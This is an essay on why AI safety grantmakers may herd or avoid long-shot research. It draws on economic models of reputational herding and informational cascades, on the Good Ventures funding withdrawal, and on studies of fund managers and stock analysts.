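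Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that concern for reputation can keep Ann from giving her honest view, even though she has nobody to copy. In their symmetric model, evaluators reveal their honest view only if the prior odds aren't too lopsided compared with the quality of their information. With the numbers above, the prior chance must be between 35% and 65%. Outside that range, even an evaluator with a contrary signal would expect the common view to turn out right, and would go along with it.

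Long shots are far outside that range if observers judge evaluators by whether they predicted success. Evaluators in the model then do whatever looked best before they investigated, so they may still all support a particular long shot if the field already believes it is worth the money. The investigation is wasted, because an evaluator who discovers that an obscure agenda is much better than it looks, or that a fashionable one is much worse, will keep quiet.

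### Informational cascades

Evaluators who don't care about reputation may still copy one another, because other people's choices contain information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who knows about the rejections has good reason to doubt the paper, even after reading and liking it. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is to follow the people before them, regardless of their own information. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

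To see how quickly this can happen, suppose each evaluator's signal is right 65% of the time and half of all proposals are good. Ann follows her signal. Ben follows his if it matches her decision, and flips a coin if it doesn't. If both fund the proposal, a third evaluator, Cara, should fund it too, even if her own signal is bad. Her signal and Ann's cancel out, and Ben's decision still favors funding because he was more likely to have had a good signal than a bad one. A fourth evaluator, Dan, knows Cara would have funded the proposal regardless of her signal, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position she was, so he also funds the proposal whatever his own signal, as does everyone after him.

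With these numbers, there is a 77% chance that Cara will already be in a cascade, and a 31% chance that the eventual cascade will be wrong, which is barely better than the 35% error rate of one evaluator working alone. If nine evaluators instead compared signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong only 17% of the time. Banerjee's model has many options, only one of which is correct. Neill (2005) notes in *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* that in this model there is always a substantial chance that nobody picks the correct option, however many people choose.

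Stock markets have some protection against copying. As Bikhchandani and Sharma explain, buying raises a stock's price until copying the earlier buyers is no longer profitable, so later investors go back to using their own information. This protection fails if traders care enough about their reputations. Dasgupta and Prat (2004), in *Asset Price Dynamics When Traders Care About Reputation*, find that once the price reflects a strong consensus, a fund manager can make little profit by betting against it and will probably look foolish. Managers then stop trading on what they know, and the price stops becoming more accurate.

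Grants have no market price to discourage funders from copying one another. The nearest equivalent is diminishing returns. A well-funded group can do less with the next dollar, so later funders have a reason to look elsewhere. This only counters a consensus in favour of a project. When every funder so far has declined a proposal, its first dollar is still as valuable as ever, but later evaluators may take the lack of funding as a bad sign.

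Shared goals also help. Bikhchandani and Sharma consider investors who care about everyone's returns as much as their own. These investors will often act on a contrary signal, at some cost to themselves, because that is the only way to share it. Cascades still form, but they form later and are much more likely to be right. AI safety funders mostly want the same outcome, and they can also tell one another what they found. But an evaluator who hears only that a respected colleague "wasn't convinced" is nearly as badly off as Cara.

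### How to tell the two apart

A list of grants can't show why funders made the same choices. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that even large sets of financial data seldom reveal the motive behind a trade. Investors may also be responding separately to the same public news rather than copying one another. Similarly, if several funders support a research group soon after it publishes an impressive result, each may have read the paper and decided independently.

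Evaluators' private estimates would be the best evidence of why they copy one another. In a cascade, Cara sincerely believes that funding the proposal is the better choice, whereas Ben, in the example where his grant has an expected value of −0.2, recommends a grant he believes is a mistake. A funder could therefore ask its evaluators to estimate a grant's value confidentially before they learn what others have decided, and again afterward. If the second estimate moves toward the consensus and the recommendation matches that estimate, the evaluator is learning from others. If the recommendation contradicts the second estimate, reputation is a likely explanation.

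Another test is to hide evaluators' names from donors and peers, which should reduce reputational herding but not affect cascades. No AI safety funder appears to have published results from either test.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Sharing detailed reasons can prevent a bad cascade, since later evaluators can see how weak the original evidence was. It helps less with someone like Ben, who already suspects the consensus is wrong but is afraid to be the one who disagrees.

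### Why some evaluators break with the consensus

Concern for reputation can also make people disagree too much. Suppose Ben, who so far has had no idea whether he is able, now has some private evidence that he is. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version of the model, he will contradict Ann if he is confident enough, and observers will recognise that doing so takes confidence. When able evaluators share the same signal and observers start from a belief of 0.5, Ben needs to be more than two-thirds sure of his own ability. When able evaluators make independent mistakes and are right 80% of the time, being 55% sure is enough. Less confident evaluators then also have a reason to contradict their colleagues, since this makes them look well informed, and some will reject or support projects only to stand out.

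In Prendergast and Stole's 1996 model, able managers learn quickly and get more precise information, so they respond strongly to what they find. Newcomers therefore exaggerate their own views to look like fast learners. Later they become too reluctant to change course, because a sharp change would suggest that their earlier views were poor. An evaluator who followed this pattern would begin with unusual grants and then renew them for too long.

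Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, predicts that the best and worst managers are the most likely to break with convention. In this model, managers know more about their own ability than the market does, and the market judges them by comparison with their peers. The comparison is more accurate for managers who use the industry's standard method, since many others face the same conditions. Managers of average ability want an accurate comparison because one unlucky result could otherwise get them fired, so they may stick with the standard method even when a new one offers a better chance of reaching any given level of return. The most able managers are far enough from dismissal to accept a less accurate comparison, and the least able benefit from one because an accurate comparison would probably get them fired.

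In AI safety, the standard method might be a grant to an established group that several other funders support. If Zwiebel is right, the evaluators who back long shots should be those with very secure positions and those with little left to lose. *The delegated portfolio management problem*, a 2009 paper that models investment managers, differs on the second group. It finds conditions under which managers with poor reputations copy others, while those with good reputations pay for their own research. It also finds a drawback to transparency, because frequent disclosure of managers' holdings makes them easier to copy. Economists have tested several of these rival predictions on stock analysts and fund managers, whose choices and results are much easier to observe than those of grantmakers.

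### One dominant funder in AI safety

Coefficient Giving is the obvious candidate for Ann's role in AI safety. Lewars (2026) argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that if Coefficient withdrew from a grantee, often no other funder could take over as its main backer. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, an appeal to donors, estimated that groups eligible for money from Good Ventures often got about 80% of their funding from it.

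A smaller funder could sensibly follow a larger one after a single decision. Suppose Coefficient's evaluators are right 75% of the time about whether a proposal is worth funding, a smaller funder's are right 65% of the time, and half of all proposals are worth funding. If Coefficient declines a proposal that the smaller funder likes, the odds that it deserves funding are (0.25 / 0.75) × (0.65 / 0.35), which gives a probability of about 38%. The smaller funder declines, and so does the next one. The applicant has received three rejections, but only Coefficient's evaluation affected the outcome.

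A refusal from Coefficient often doesn't mean that its staff judged the project to be weak. They may have lacked time, or the project may fall in an area that Good Ventures won't support. Smaller funders that know the reason can ignore such refusals, but those that see only a gap in a group's budget may wrongly conclude that Coefficient thought poorly of the work.

Lewars believes that smaller organisations usually follow the assessments of dominant funders, but gives no example of one doing so against its own judgement. He reports sitting in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. This is evidence that grantees adapt to the largest funder, which could reduce the variety of proposals before any evaluator sees them. Lewars advises wealthy donors and runs his own fund, which he acknowledges gives him a conflict of interest.

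Funders also share advisers. Coefficient Giving assembles portfolios of recommended grants for outside donors and connects them with other experts. Two donors who rely on the same adviser will tend to make the same choices, even if neither copies the other. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, agreement is reassuring because poor evaluators agree only by chance. If everyone consulted the same expert, good and poor evaluators would all agree, and their agreement would not be evidence of good judgement. A donor who doesn't know about the shared source will overestimate the evaluators' judgement.

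Following other funders is sometimes right, especially when a project could do harm. If five funders each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fund it. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Lewars notes that the paper introducing the idea recommends some conformity and information sharing. Outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether an evaluator deferred to others for this reason or to protect their reputation.

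### The appeal of neglected projects, and the temptation to wait

Donors in this field also reward evaluators for finding what others have missed. Coefficient, the dominant funder, tells outside donors that it can usually offer them opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, which encourages them to fund different things. The Long-Term Future Fund makes a similar appeal in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, promising to move "without waiting for consensus" and to support projects that other funders might find too risky. Because these are fundraising claims, they are better evidence of what appeals to donors than of what the funders do.

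The clearest documented case of an evaluator trying not to follow others is Zvi Mowshowitz, one of 12 recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, with influence over roughly $1 million. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), he says he tried to pay less attention than his colleagues did to who else had said yes or no, though he admits that "at some point, you care anyway". He gave more weight to groups whose work was hard to explain to other funders, and less to programmes that bring new people into the field, partly because he expected others to favour them. He also avoided making large grants to METR, a respected group that tests advanced AI models, because it could raise money elsewhere. But he still saw value in giving such groups small amounts as an endorsement, which makes sense only if other funders pay attention to who has given.

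Other people influenced Mowshowitz's decisions. He had well over 100 applications to assess and felt most confident when he could verify excellent work or when someone he trusted was involved or vouched for it. Relying on a trusted colleague's opinion is how a cascade starts, though it's also a reasonable way to save time.

Funders can go too far in giving less to a group because they expect others to pay for it. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, told Austin Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that recommenders may rank a good organisation low because they expect someone else to fund it first. He therefore thinks the donor should decide last, after checking the recommenders' reasoning for this kind of gaming.

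Waiting makes sense only if funders disagree about what else is worth funding. Suppose a long shot would do 2 units of good, and a smaller funder could spend the same money on another grant worth 1 unit. The smaller funder can pay for the long shot now or wait and hope that Coefficient will. If it thinks Coefficient's alternative grant is also worth 1 unit, waiting never helps, because the other funder's money does 1 unit of good whichever of them pays, and waiting adds the risk that neither will. But if it thinks Coefficient's alternative is worthless, it should wait whenever it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that Coefficient will pay. If two funders think this way about each other, both may wait and leave the project unfunded.

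A large funder can create the same problem by subtracting other funders' grants from its own. One anonymous grantee said that Coefficient cut its grant to the grantee's group by $200,000, the full amount the group had just received through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The group had no more money than if the smaller fund had given it nothing, while Coefficient had $200,000 more for its own priorities. A smaller funder that expects this will prefer projects that the larger one is sure to reject.

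No AI safety funder appears to have publicly described copying another against its own judgement. Few would admit to it, so the lack of such accounts isn't strong evidence that it doesn't happen. Established groups such as FAR.AI share several backers, but those funders may have separately concluded that the work was good. Unusual, risky projects seldom interest several funders, so they are less likely to suffer because funders wait for one another than because one rejects them early and nobody reconsiders.

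## Why grants that are easy to defend get recommended

Evaluators look at far more projects than they recommend, so many proposals fail before they reach anyone who could approve them. Each recommendation then has to persuade someone who knows less about the research. *Projects, People and Processes* (Karnofsky, 2017) describes how this need to persuade can distort a funder's choices. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, and at the time he and Cari Tuna signed off on its grants. From what he had seen, programme officers (the staff who investigate and recommend grants) often put forward the grants they could easily justify instead of the ones they thought best. He gave no figures to support this impression, but few people were better placed to form one.

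### Three ways to delegate

Karnofsky thought the problem depended on how much donors delegate, and illustrated this with a grant for malaria research. With a project-based approach, a programme officer brings the donor a promising proposal, and the donor decides whether it will probably work. With a people-based approach, the donor chooses a programme officer they trust and funds what that person recommends, even without knowing the details. With a process-based approach, the funder sets criteria, asks several reviewers to score each proposal, and combines the scores by a fixed rule. Government agencies such as the US National Institutes of Health often work this way.

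The temptation to recommend grants that are easy to justify comes from the project-based approach, in which the person who knows the least makes the decision. Companies have this problem too, but Karnofsky thought it was worse in philanthropy, because one family may be giving away a fortune in fields where it has never worked, and there is usually no quick way to measure whether a grant is going well. A donor who keeps overruling good programme officers may therefore never discover the mistake, whereas a chief executive who keeps overruling good engineers will eventually see the effect on sales.

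Having reviewers score proposals brings in more expertise, but applicants learn to write for the criteria, and averaging many opinions makes it hard for an unusual bet to get funded. Karnofsky thought this approach suited funders who mainly want to avoid looking unfair or supporting poor work.

He preferred the people-based approach for hits-based giving. But it requires donors to know whom to trust, and he knew of no reliable way to judge people except working with them for a long time. A funder that just backed impressive people would end up supporting those who had already succeeded, in fields that were already popular. Open Philanthropy therefore questioned its programme officers closely about most of their grants, but deferred to them entirely on about a tenth of the portfolio.

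This solution makes reputation more important. An evaluator whom the donor trusts doesn't have to persuade the donor of every grant, but has to earn that trust first. The obvious way to earn it is to recommend grants the donor can understand. Some kinds of research are much easier to explain than others, so new evaluators have good reason to start with defensible projects and leave the long shots for later. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, describes how this worked one level up. He credits Karnofsky's earlier organisation, the charity evaluator GiveWell, with showing its reasoning so openly that Dustin Moskovitz came to trust it, and later trusted Open Philanthropy with much more money.

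### What an approver can't check

Suppose a typical grant does 2 units of good per dollar. An evaluator estimates that a benchmark would do 4 units per dollar and that a theoretical agenda with the same budget would do 6. Both estimates already allow for the evaluator's own doubts. The evidence for the benchmark is mostly documented, such as how many people used the team's previous ones. The case for the agenda rests on months of conversation and the evaluator's sense that these researchers are unusually good.

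The approver can check most of the case for the benchmark but very little of the case for the agenda, so they accept 90% of the benchmark's claimed advantage over a typical grant and only 20% of the agenda's. They therefore value the benchmark at 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 units and the agenda at 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8. If the bar for approval is 3, only the benchmark gets funded.

It is reasonable for the approver to mark the agenda down, because evaluators do sometimes get carried away, and from a distance enthusiasm looks a lot like insight. But the evaluator had already marked it down for uncertainty, so the agenda is discounted twice.

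An evaluator who expects this may never propose the agenda. Suppose they have time to write up only one of the two, and the benchmark has a 95% chance of approval while the agenda has 30%. Writing up the benchmark is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 units on average, and writing up the agenda is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. Even an evaluator who didn't care about their reputation would choose the benchmark, and would switch only if the agenda's chance of approval rose above 63%.

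If every rejection also made approvers trust the evaluator less, and that loss were equivalent to 1 unit of good, the agenda would need a 68% chance of approval. If the loss were equivalent to 5 units, it would need 78%. With these invented numbers, most of the evaluator's caution comes from the difficulty of explaining the agenda, and fear for their reputation adds less. Karnofsky's observation is therefore weaker evidence of career concerns than it first appears, since programme officers who cared only about doing good would behave in much the same way. Protecting evaluators from blame would do little for the agenda in this example, whereas an approver who could judge the mathematics might fund it immediately.

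Simple cases also take less time to evaluate. In *$500M+/year in GCR spending* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks), a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote in late 2025 that the organisation had recently become much faster at making low-risk technical grants and spent less staff time on each. This is a sensible improvement, but it changes which grants are worth an evaluator's time. The long shot in the earlier example did 2.5 times as much good as the safe grant. If it also took four times as many hours to investigate and approve, an evaluator who was short of time but not money would do more good with safe grants.

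### Rewards for what people can measure

Holmstrom and the economist Paul Milgrom studied a more general version of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. Rewarding the measured tasks makes the employee work harder on those, partly by taking effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores, so teachers spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging things like curiosity and creative thinking.

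Suppose one task is measurable and the other isn't. Whether the employer should reward the measurable one at all depends on the sign of

$$B_1 - sB_2,$$

where $B_1$ is the value of an extra hour on the measurable task, $B_2$ is the value of an extra hour on the other, and $s$ is the number of hours the employee takes from the second task for each hour added to the first. If an hour spent finding safe grants is worth 0.8 units and an hour spent finding long shots is worth 2, the expression is negative whenever $s$ is above 0.4. An evaluator who gives up half an hour of searching for long shots for each extra hour spent on safe grants is past that point, so any reward for visible results does more harm than good.

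Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can then be the best contract, as long as the employee is willing to do some of both tasks without a bonus. AI safety evaluators probably are, since most of them care about the outcome and already earn a salary. But on a fixed salary, they still tend to get approvals, praise and bigger budgets for work that senior colleagues can see, even if nobody intends this. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. For a funder, that would mean having some staff look only for long shots, so that nobody compares their results with those of colleagues who fund benchmarks.

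Theoretical alignment research is especially hard to measure in its early years. After a year, a team that builds benchmarks can report how many models it has tested and who uses the results. A team looking for a proof about neural networks might have a theorem that holds only under simplifying assumptions. The theorem is close to worthless unless someone can later relax those assumptions, and even experts may not know for years whether that is possible. A funder can ask for papers in the meantime, but this shifts the pressure to show results from the evaluator to the researchers, who will choose problems that produce papers if they need papers to keep their funding.

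### Successes that nobody sees

A funder's records show which grants failed, but usually not which successes the funder missed. Using the two kinds of grant in the earlier example, an evaluator who makes 40 safe grants has about 32 successes and 8 failures, for 32 units of good. An evaluator who makes 40 long-shot grants has about 2 successes and 38 failures, for 80 units. The second evaluator does more good on average, but there is a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that all 40 grants fail. The 48 units that the first evaluator gave up aren't recorded anywhere, because nobody knows which of the rejected long shots would have worked.

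Funders occasionally discover a mistake of this kind. In a March 2024 review, Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger wrote that the organisation had been too slow to work on lead poisoning. It had seen lead as a possible cause since 2019 and had commissioned a report that came out in 2021, but it took another two and a half years to begin serious work and made only three lead-related grants in between. At one point staff held back because GiveWell seemed to have the problem covered. Later they waited for more research, and then for a decision about budgets. Berger thought each delay had seemed reasonable on its own, but that together they were a mistake caused by excessive caution.

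Lead poisoning is an unusually easy case to judge in hindsight. About half of children in low- and middle-income countries have blood lead levels high enough to warrant action, so anyone can see that the problem remained while the funder waited. There is no similar evidence after a funder rejects an alignment agenda, and if the researchers who proposed it take other jobs, nobody learns whether it would have worked.

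Favaloro's team at Open Philanthropy looked for technical safety grants it was missing and found few that were excellent. This is some evidence against a large backlog of neglected long shots. But such a search can only find projects that someone has already developed, and researchers who expect to be refused may never develop theirs. The team also had to judge which grants were excellent, so if its standards favoured work that was easy to defend, the search would have had the same bias.

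### Whether anyone knows who made the grant

Grantmakers often say that their work is largely invisible. Researchers have papers with their names on them, while a grantmaker's main product is a confidential write-up. If people outside the organisation don't know who recommended a grant, its failure can't damage the evaluator's standing with them. This is a serious objection to the idea that evaluators avoid long shots for fear of looking foolish to the whole field.

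That argument is weaker inside the organisation, where managers know who recommended what. Their opinion may matter even more when outsiders can't see an evaluator's record, because the evaluator then depends on references from a few senior people to get another job. At Coefficient, though, those people probably understand that risky grants often fail.

An evaluator's role may also be less visible when a grant succeeds than when it causes a public row. Researchers get most of the credit for a successful project, and the evaluator is one of many people who helped. Critics want to know who approved a grant that causes a row, but this mostly happens when people find the grant objectionable, and rarely because a theory turned out to be wrong.

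### Failure and embarrassment

Funders often use "risk" to mean two things. Failure risk is the chance that a project produces nothing useful. Association risk is the chance that a grant embarrasses the funder, whether or not the research succeeds. A project can easily be high in one and low in the other, so a "low-risk" grant could be low in either.

Open Philanthropy's grant towards the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a historic house near Oxford, went wrong almost entirely through association. The house was to be a venue for workshops and conferences on catastrophic risks, and people did use it for that. But critics mocked it as a castle for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Berger had considered the purchase no great risk to Open Philanthropy and hadn't objected. In his 2024 review he called that a mistake, because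 the ridicule harmed many people and organisations that had nothing to do with the house. (The funder also asked for its sale, since the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been another large donor, left less money for such things.)

Berger drew the fairly narrow lesson that Coefficient Giving should set a higher bar for grants that might look extravagant or irresponsible at the expense of other groups. He still wanted it to make large bets that could fail outright, even embarrassingly, and he warned that fear for its reputation can paralyse a funder.

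That is partly a correction toward the reputation-neutral benchmark, which includes harm to other people. If a grant would do 2 units of good but has a 3% chance of causing a scandal that does 20 units of harm to unrelated groups, its expected value is 1.4 units. An evaluator who subtracts the 0.6 units of expected harm isn't being timid, but also subtracting something for their own discomfort is reputational bias.

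### The Good Ventures withdrawal

The best-documented dispute over association risk in this field began in 2024. Tuna originally made transparency a core part of Good Ventures and created a blog about the foundation's work and what it was learning, according to *Good Ventures*, a Stanford business school case study (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray, 2015). In March 2024, Berger wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz gave staff an appropriate level of deference, and that he expected this to continue.

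In June, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and by default take on no new causes in the near term. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one field. It said working on so many things had taken too much of its leaders' time and energy, and the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also said the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

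Berger shared the announcement on an online forum for effective altruists, under the title *An update from Good Ventures*. He apologised to the affected grantees and said that his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention. He said the foundation wouldn't fund some new areas that staff had wanted to explore, such as research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. There was no full list of affected areas, but forum readers named wild animal welfare and the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp. Much of the withdrawal therefore had nothing to do with AI.

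Moskovitz then said, in reply to questions, that Good Ventures had pulled back where "low conviction" coincided with the "highest pain potential". He repeatedly objected when people reduced this to public relations, because controversial grants also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He also felt responsible for what he funded. He had become uncomfortable with parts of the rationality community, a network centred on the discussion site LessWrong that has long been involved in AI safety. He preferred to stop supporting it "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

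Moskovitz first tried to avoid only the individual grants that would cause problems, but he gave up because he could not predict well enough which ones those would be. A donor who cannot predict this can either accept some unpleasant surprises or exclude whole categories of grants, including many that would never have caused trouble. Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong and had lost its eligibility for the money, complained that the new policy worked like a blacklist. Moskovitz replied that the policy had needed to be broad.

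One reader suggested that Good Ventures give a large endowment to an independent group, which could then fund unusual work without involving the donors. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. He said that many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. The only connection was a 2019 grant to a group that later backed Boudin in work unrelated to the grant. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin. Delegation can make it easier to fund projects the donor doesn't understand, but it gives the donor much less protection from embarrassing ones.

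### "Obviously" low risk

Habryka took his criticism further in the April 2025 podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He claimed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around late 2023, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said that after that, even a good project's reputational risk had to be *obviously* low, not just low, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

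If he was right, evaluators faced the same problem with embarrassment as with failure. An evaluator might spend weeks getting to know the people involved in a project and become confident that it was harmless, but a donor with ten minutes to spare would see an odd topic or a controversial name. Without a chance to explain, the evaluator would drop the project, and the donor would never learn that it had been considered.

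Habryka's account needs some caution, since his organisation had lost funding and he thinks Open Philanthropy's overall effect on the world has been bad. The hosts also called the episode "pretty one sided" and said nobody involved was happy about that. Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response. Some listeners who commented on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* thought Habryka had reduced Moskovitz's reasons to reputation after Moskovitz had specifically objected to this. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had disputed particular misreadings but confirmed the general picture. The original discussion gives some support to both sides. In it, Moskovitz accepted that reputation was one factor but denied that it was the main way to understand the decision. He also accepted, on Habryka's word, that his decisions were having a chilling effect on staff, and said that he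 hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it.

Later in 2024, Open Philanthropy's staff disputed the impression that unconventional groups couldn't get funding. They said that most guesses about why they had declined a grant were wrong, and that Good Ventures was among the more flexible of the AI donors they advised. They had also helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors in a year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. But they acknowledged that those donors turned down most of their recommendations, so a group that lost Good Ventures' support couldn't count on replacing it.

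Good Ventures partly reversed its position in October 2025. According to a comment added to *An update from Good Ventures*, it was now willing to support research on the moral status of AI systems. It would also consider a wider range of AI policy work on the political right, and some research on the long-term future, case by case. Open Philanthropy played down the change because it could increasingly turn to other donors. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from other donors, more than double the year before, but Good Ventures still provided most of the money.

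In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka also calls the Survival and Flourishing Fund risk averse, although its money comes from Tallinn. If that criticism is fair, dependence on Good Ventures can't fully explain funders' caution.

### The risks of a mathematical agenda

Mathematical alignment research usually combines a high risk of failure with a low association risk. If Resolution never proves a useful guarantee about neural networks, the most likely outcome is papers that few people read, which would be hard to turn into a scandal. A donor might have little conviction about such an agenda, but the areas Good Ventures withdrew from combined low conviction with a high potential for pain. Moskovitz said that the foundation would still fund plenty of weird things, and that AI safety deserved more of its attention than before.

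Some of the work that Good Ventures avoided wasn't especially likely to fail. A group that briefs conservative politicians on AI can show within a year whether the politicians took the meetings and read the proposals. Good Ventures' withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that funders avoid research because it will probably fail.

Moskovitz's account is much better evidence that evaluators can lose discretion because of how their grants turn out. He wrote that he had deferred to Open Philanthropy for a long time, had disagreed with the results too often, and no longer trusted its judgement enough to rely on it by default. This is very close to what the career-concerns models predict, except that the results he objected to were mostly unwelcome associations, not failed research. An evaluator who saw this would have learned to be careful about controversial people and topics, but would have had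 no new reason to avoid difficult mathematical research.

Those lessons can overlap, because association risk often depends on who is doing the research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, did much of the early mathematical work on alignment and has close ties to the rationality community. Two groups could propose work on the same theorem and have different odds of funding because of the people they associate with. If evaluators rejected the less respectable group, outsiders looking at a list of grants might conclude that the evaluators disliked theory.

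A very large grant can also embarrass its funder if it fails. Hardly anyone would notice if a $300,000 theory project failed. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution even though spending that much on mathematics that never worked could look extravagant in the way that worried Berger after Wytham Abbey.

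## What fund managers and venture capitalists do

Nobody appears to have tracked what happens to AI safety evaluators whose grants fail. Economists have tracked mutual fund managers and stock analysts, whose decisions are recorded and whose results arrive within months. Their studies test two predictions of the career-concerns models: that people with short track records avoid standing out, and that people who have fallen behind take bigger risks.

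### Young fund managers with unusual portfolios

A mutual fund invests the savings of many people, often in shares that a single manager picks. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers who had sole charge of an American share fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted managers as terminated if they lost the fund and, by the next year, ran less money or none. By this measure, about 15.5% of managers were terminated each year. Some probably left by choice, but the 98 who vanished from the industry had the worst average returns, and only four of them were over 60.

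Poor returns raised the risk of termination more for younger managers. A return ten percentage points below the average raised the chance of termination by 7 percentage points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 points for a 34-year-old. Holmstrom's model predicts this, since one result changes opinion of a manager more when the manager's record is short. But Chevalier and Ellison note that older managers may simply be harder to remove.

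Success also protected young managers much less than failure hurt them. Among those under 45, each percentage point below the market's risk-adjusted return raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 percentage points, while each point above it reduced that chance by only about 0.3. If a young manager made a bet that would either gain or lose ten points, losing would raise the risk of termination by about 17 points and winning would lower it by about 3. The bet would need an 84% chance of winning to leave the manager's job as safe as before. For managers aged 45 and over, gains and losses both had small effects.

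Chevalier and Ellison then tested whether unusual choices in themselves put managers' jobs at risk. They measured how far each manager's mix of industries departed from the average for similar funds, and compared managers who had earned the same return. Unusual choices carried a clear risk only for managers who trailed the market. In that group, managers whose mix was one standard deviation further from the average were more likely to lose their jobs, by 4.5 percentage points at age 35 and 2.7 points at age 45. Among managers who beat the market, the estimated increase was 2 points at age 35 and close to zero at 45, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

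Young managers behaved more cautiously. Managers ten years younger than average held portfolios 11% or 12% closer to the norm and took about 7% less risk from picking particular stocks. These differences are modest, and age, fund size and the other factors in the analysis explained only about a tenth of the variation in boldness. Comparing younger and older managers also can't show that the same person grows bolder with age.

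Fund companies may have had reasons to punish boldness that were unrelated to judging managers' ability. People who buy a growth fund expect it to hold growth stocks, and may feel misled if it doesn't. Jeff Vinik ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, which beat 80% of growth funds in 1995 while the press criticised its heavy investment in technology companies. In 1996 Vinik moved much of the fund into cash and bonds, trailed the market by six percentage points, and left despite an excellent overall record. A donor who gave money for AI safety and found that it had paid for abstract mathematics might have a similar complaint, even if the evaluator had good reasons for funding the work.

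Fund companies can also dismiss managers to reassure investors. Investors withdraw money after a bad year, and Chevalier and Ellison estimate that replacing the manager cut this response by almost half, although a second method gave a less certain result. A company could therefore gain by dismissing a manager it still considered able. Similarly, an organisation that advises donors could dismiss an evaluator it still considered able because the donors no longer trusted them.

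### Analysts who disagree with the consensus

Stock analysts at brokerage firms publish forecasts of companies' earnings, and investors call the average forecast the consensus. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over forecasts far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. This suggests that disagreement itself hurt their careers, as Scharfstein and Stein's theory of herding implies. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, revised their forecasts more often and published later, which gave them time to see what others thought.

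The penalty may have shrunk since then. *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (Marcelino, 2015), a master's dissertation, repeated the test on data from 1983 to 2013. Bold analysts still lost their jobs more often, but the effect was smaller, and it weakened after regulators tightened the rules for analysts in the early 2000s. Boldness also became more closely linked to promotion. These results are only suggestive, because Marcelino counted anyone who disappeared from the main forecast database as having lost their job, and some of them will have left for better jobs.

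Employers tolerate some kinds of disagreement with the consensus. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus tended to have better careers than equally accurate colleagues. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, when an analyst's firm was helping to sell shares in the company the analyst covered. Analysts could apparently depart from the consensus quite safely when doing so made their employer money. By analogy, an evaluator might find it easier to back an unusual project that a donor already likes than one that needs a long explanation.

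It is harder to tell whether conformity wastes useful information. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that bold forecasts were more accurate than those that followed the herd, and that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had more experience or had been accurate in the past. Cautious analysts may therefore have been withholding useful information. But perhaps analysts mostly leave the consensus when they know something unusual, in which case those who stayed with it had little to add.

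### Whether a better reputation makes people bolder

Comparisons between newcomers and veterans don't separate the effects of reputation from those of skill, age and experience. Awards make this easier because winning one suddenly improves a person's reputation without making them more skilled. Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, compared analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award. Subtracting the runners-up's change in behaviour from the winners' removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a turbulent market. The winners herded less afterwards. *Consequences of Winning*, Yan's dissertation, describes the motive for herding as a wish to avoid being "uniquely wrong", even if that means being wrong more often.

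In Yan's model, the change has two causes. Analysts with a high reputation lose less from a bad outcome, and they are more confident in their own information. Only the first involves fear of blame. If the award mainly made analysts more confident, protecting people from the consequences of failure would reduce herding less than Yan's result suggests.

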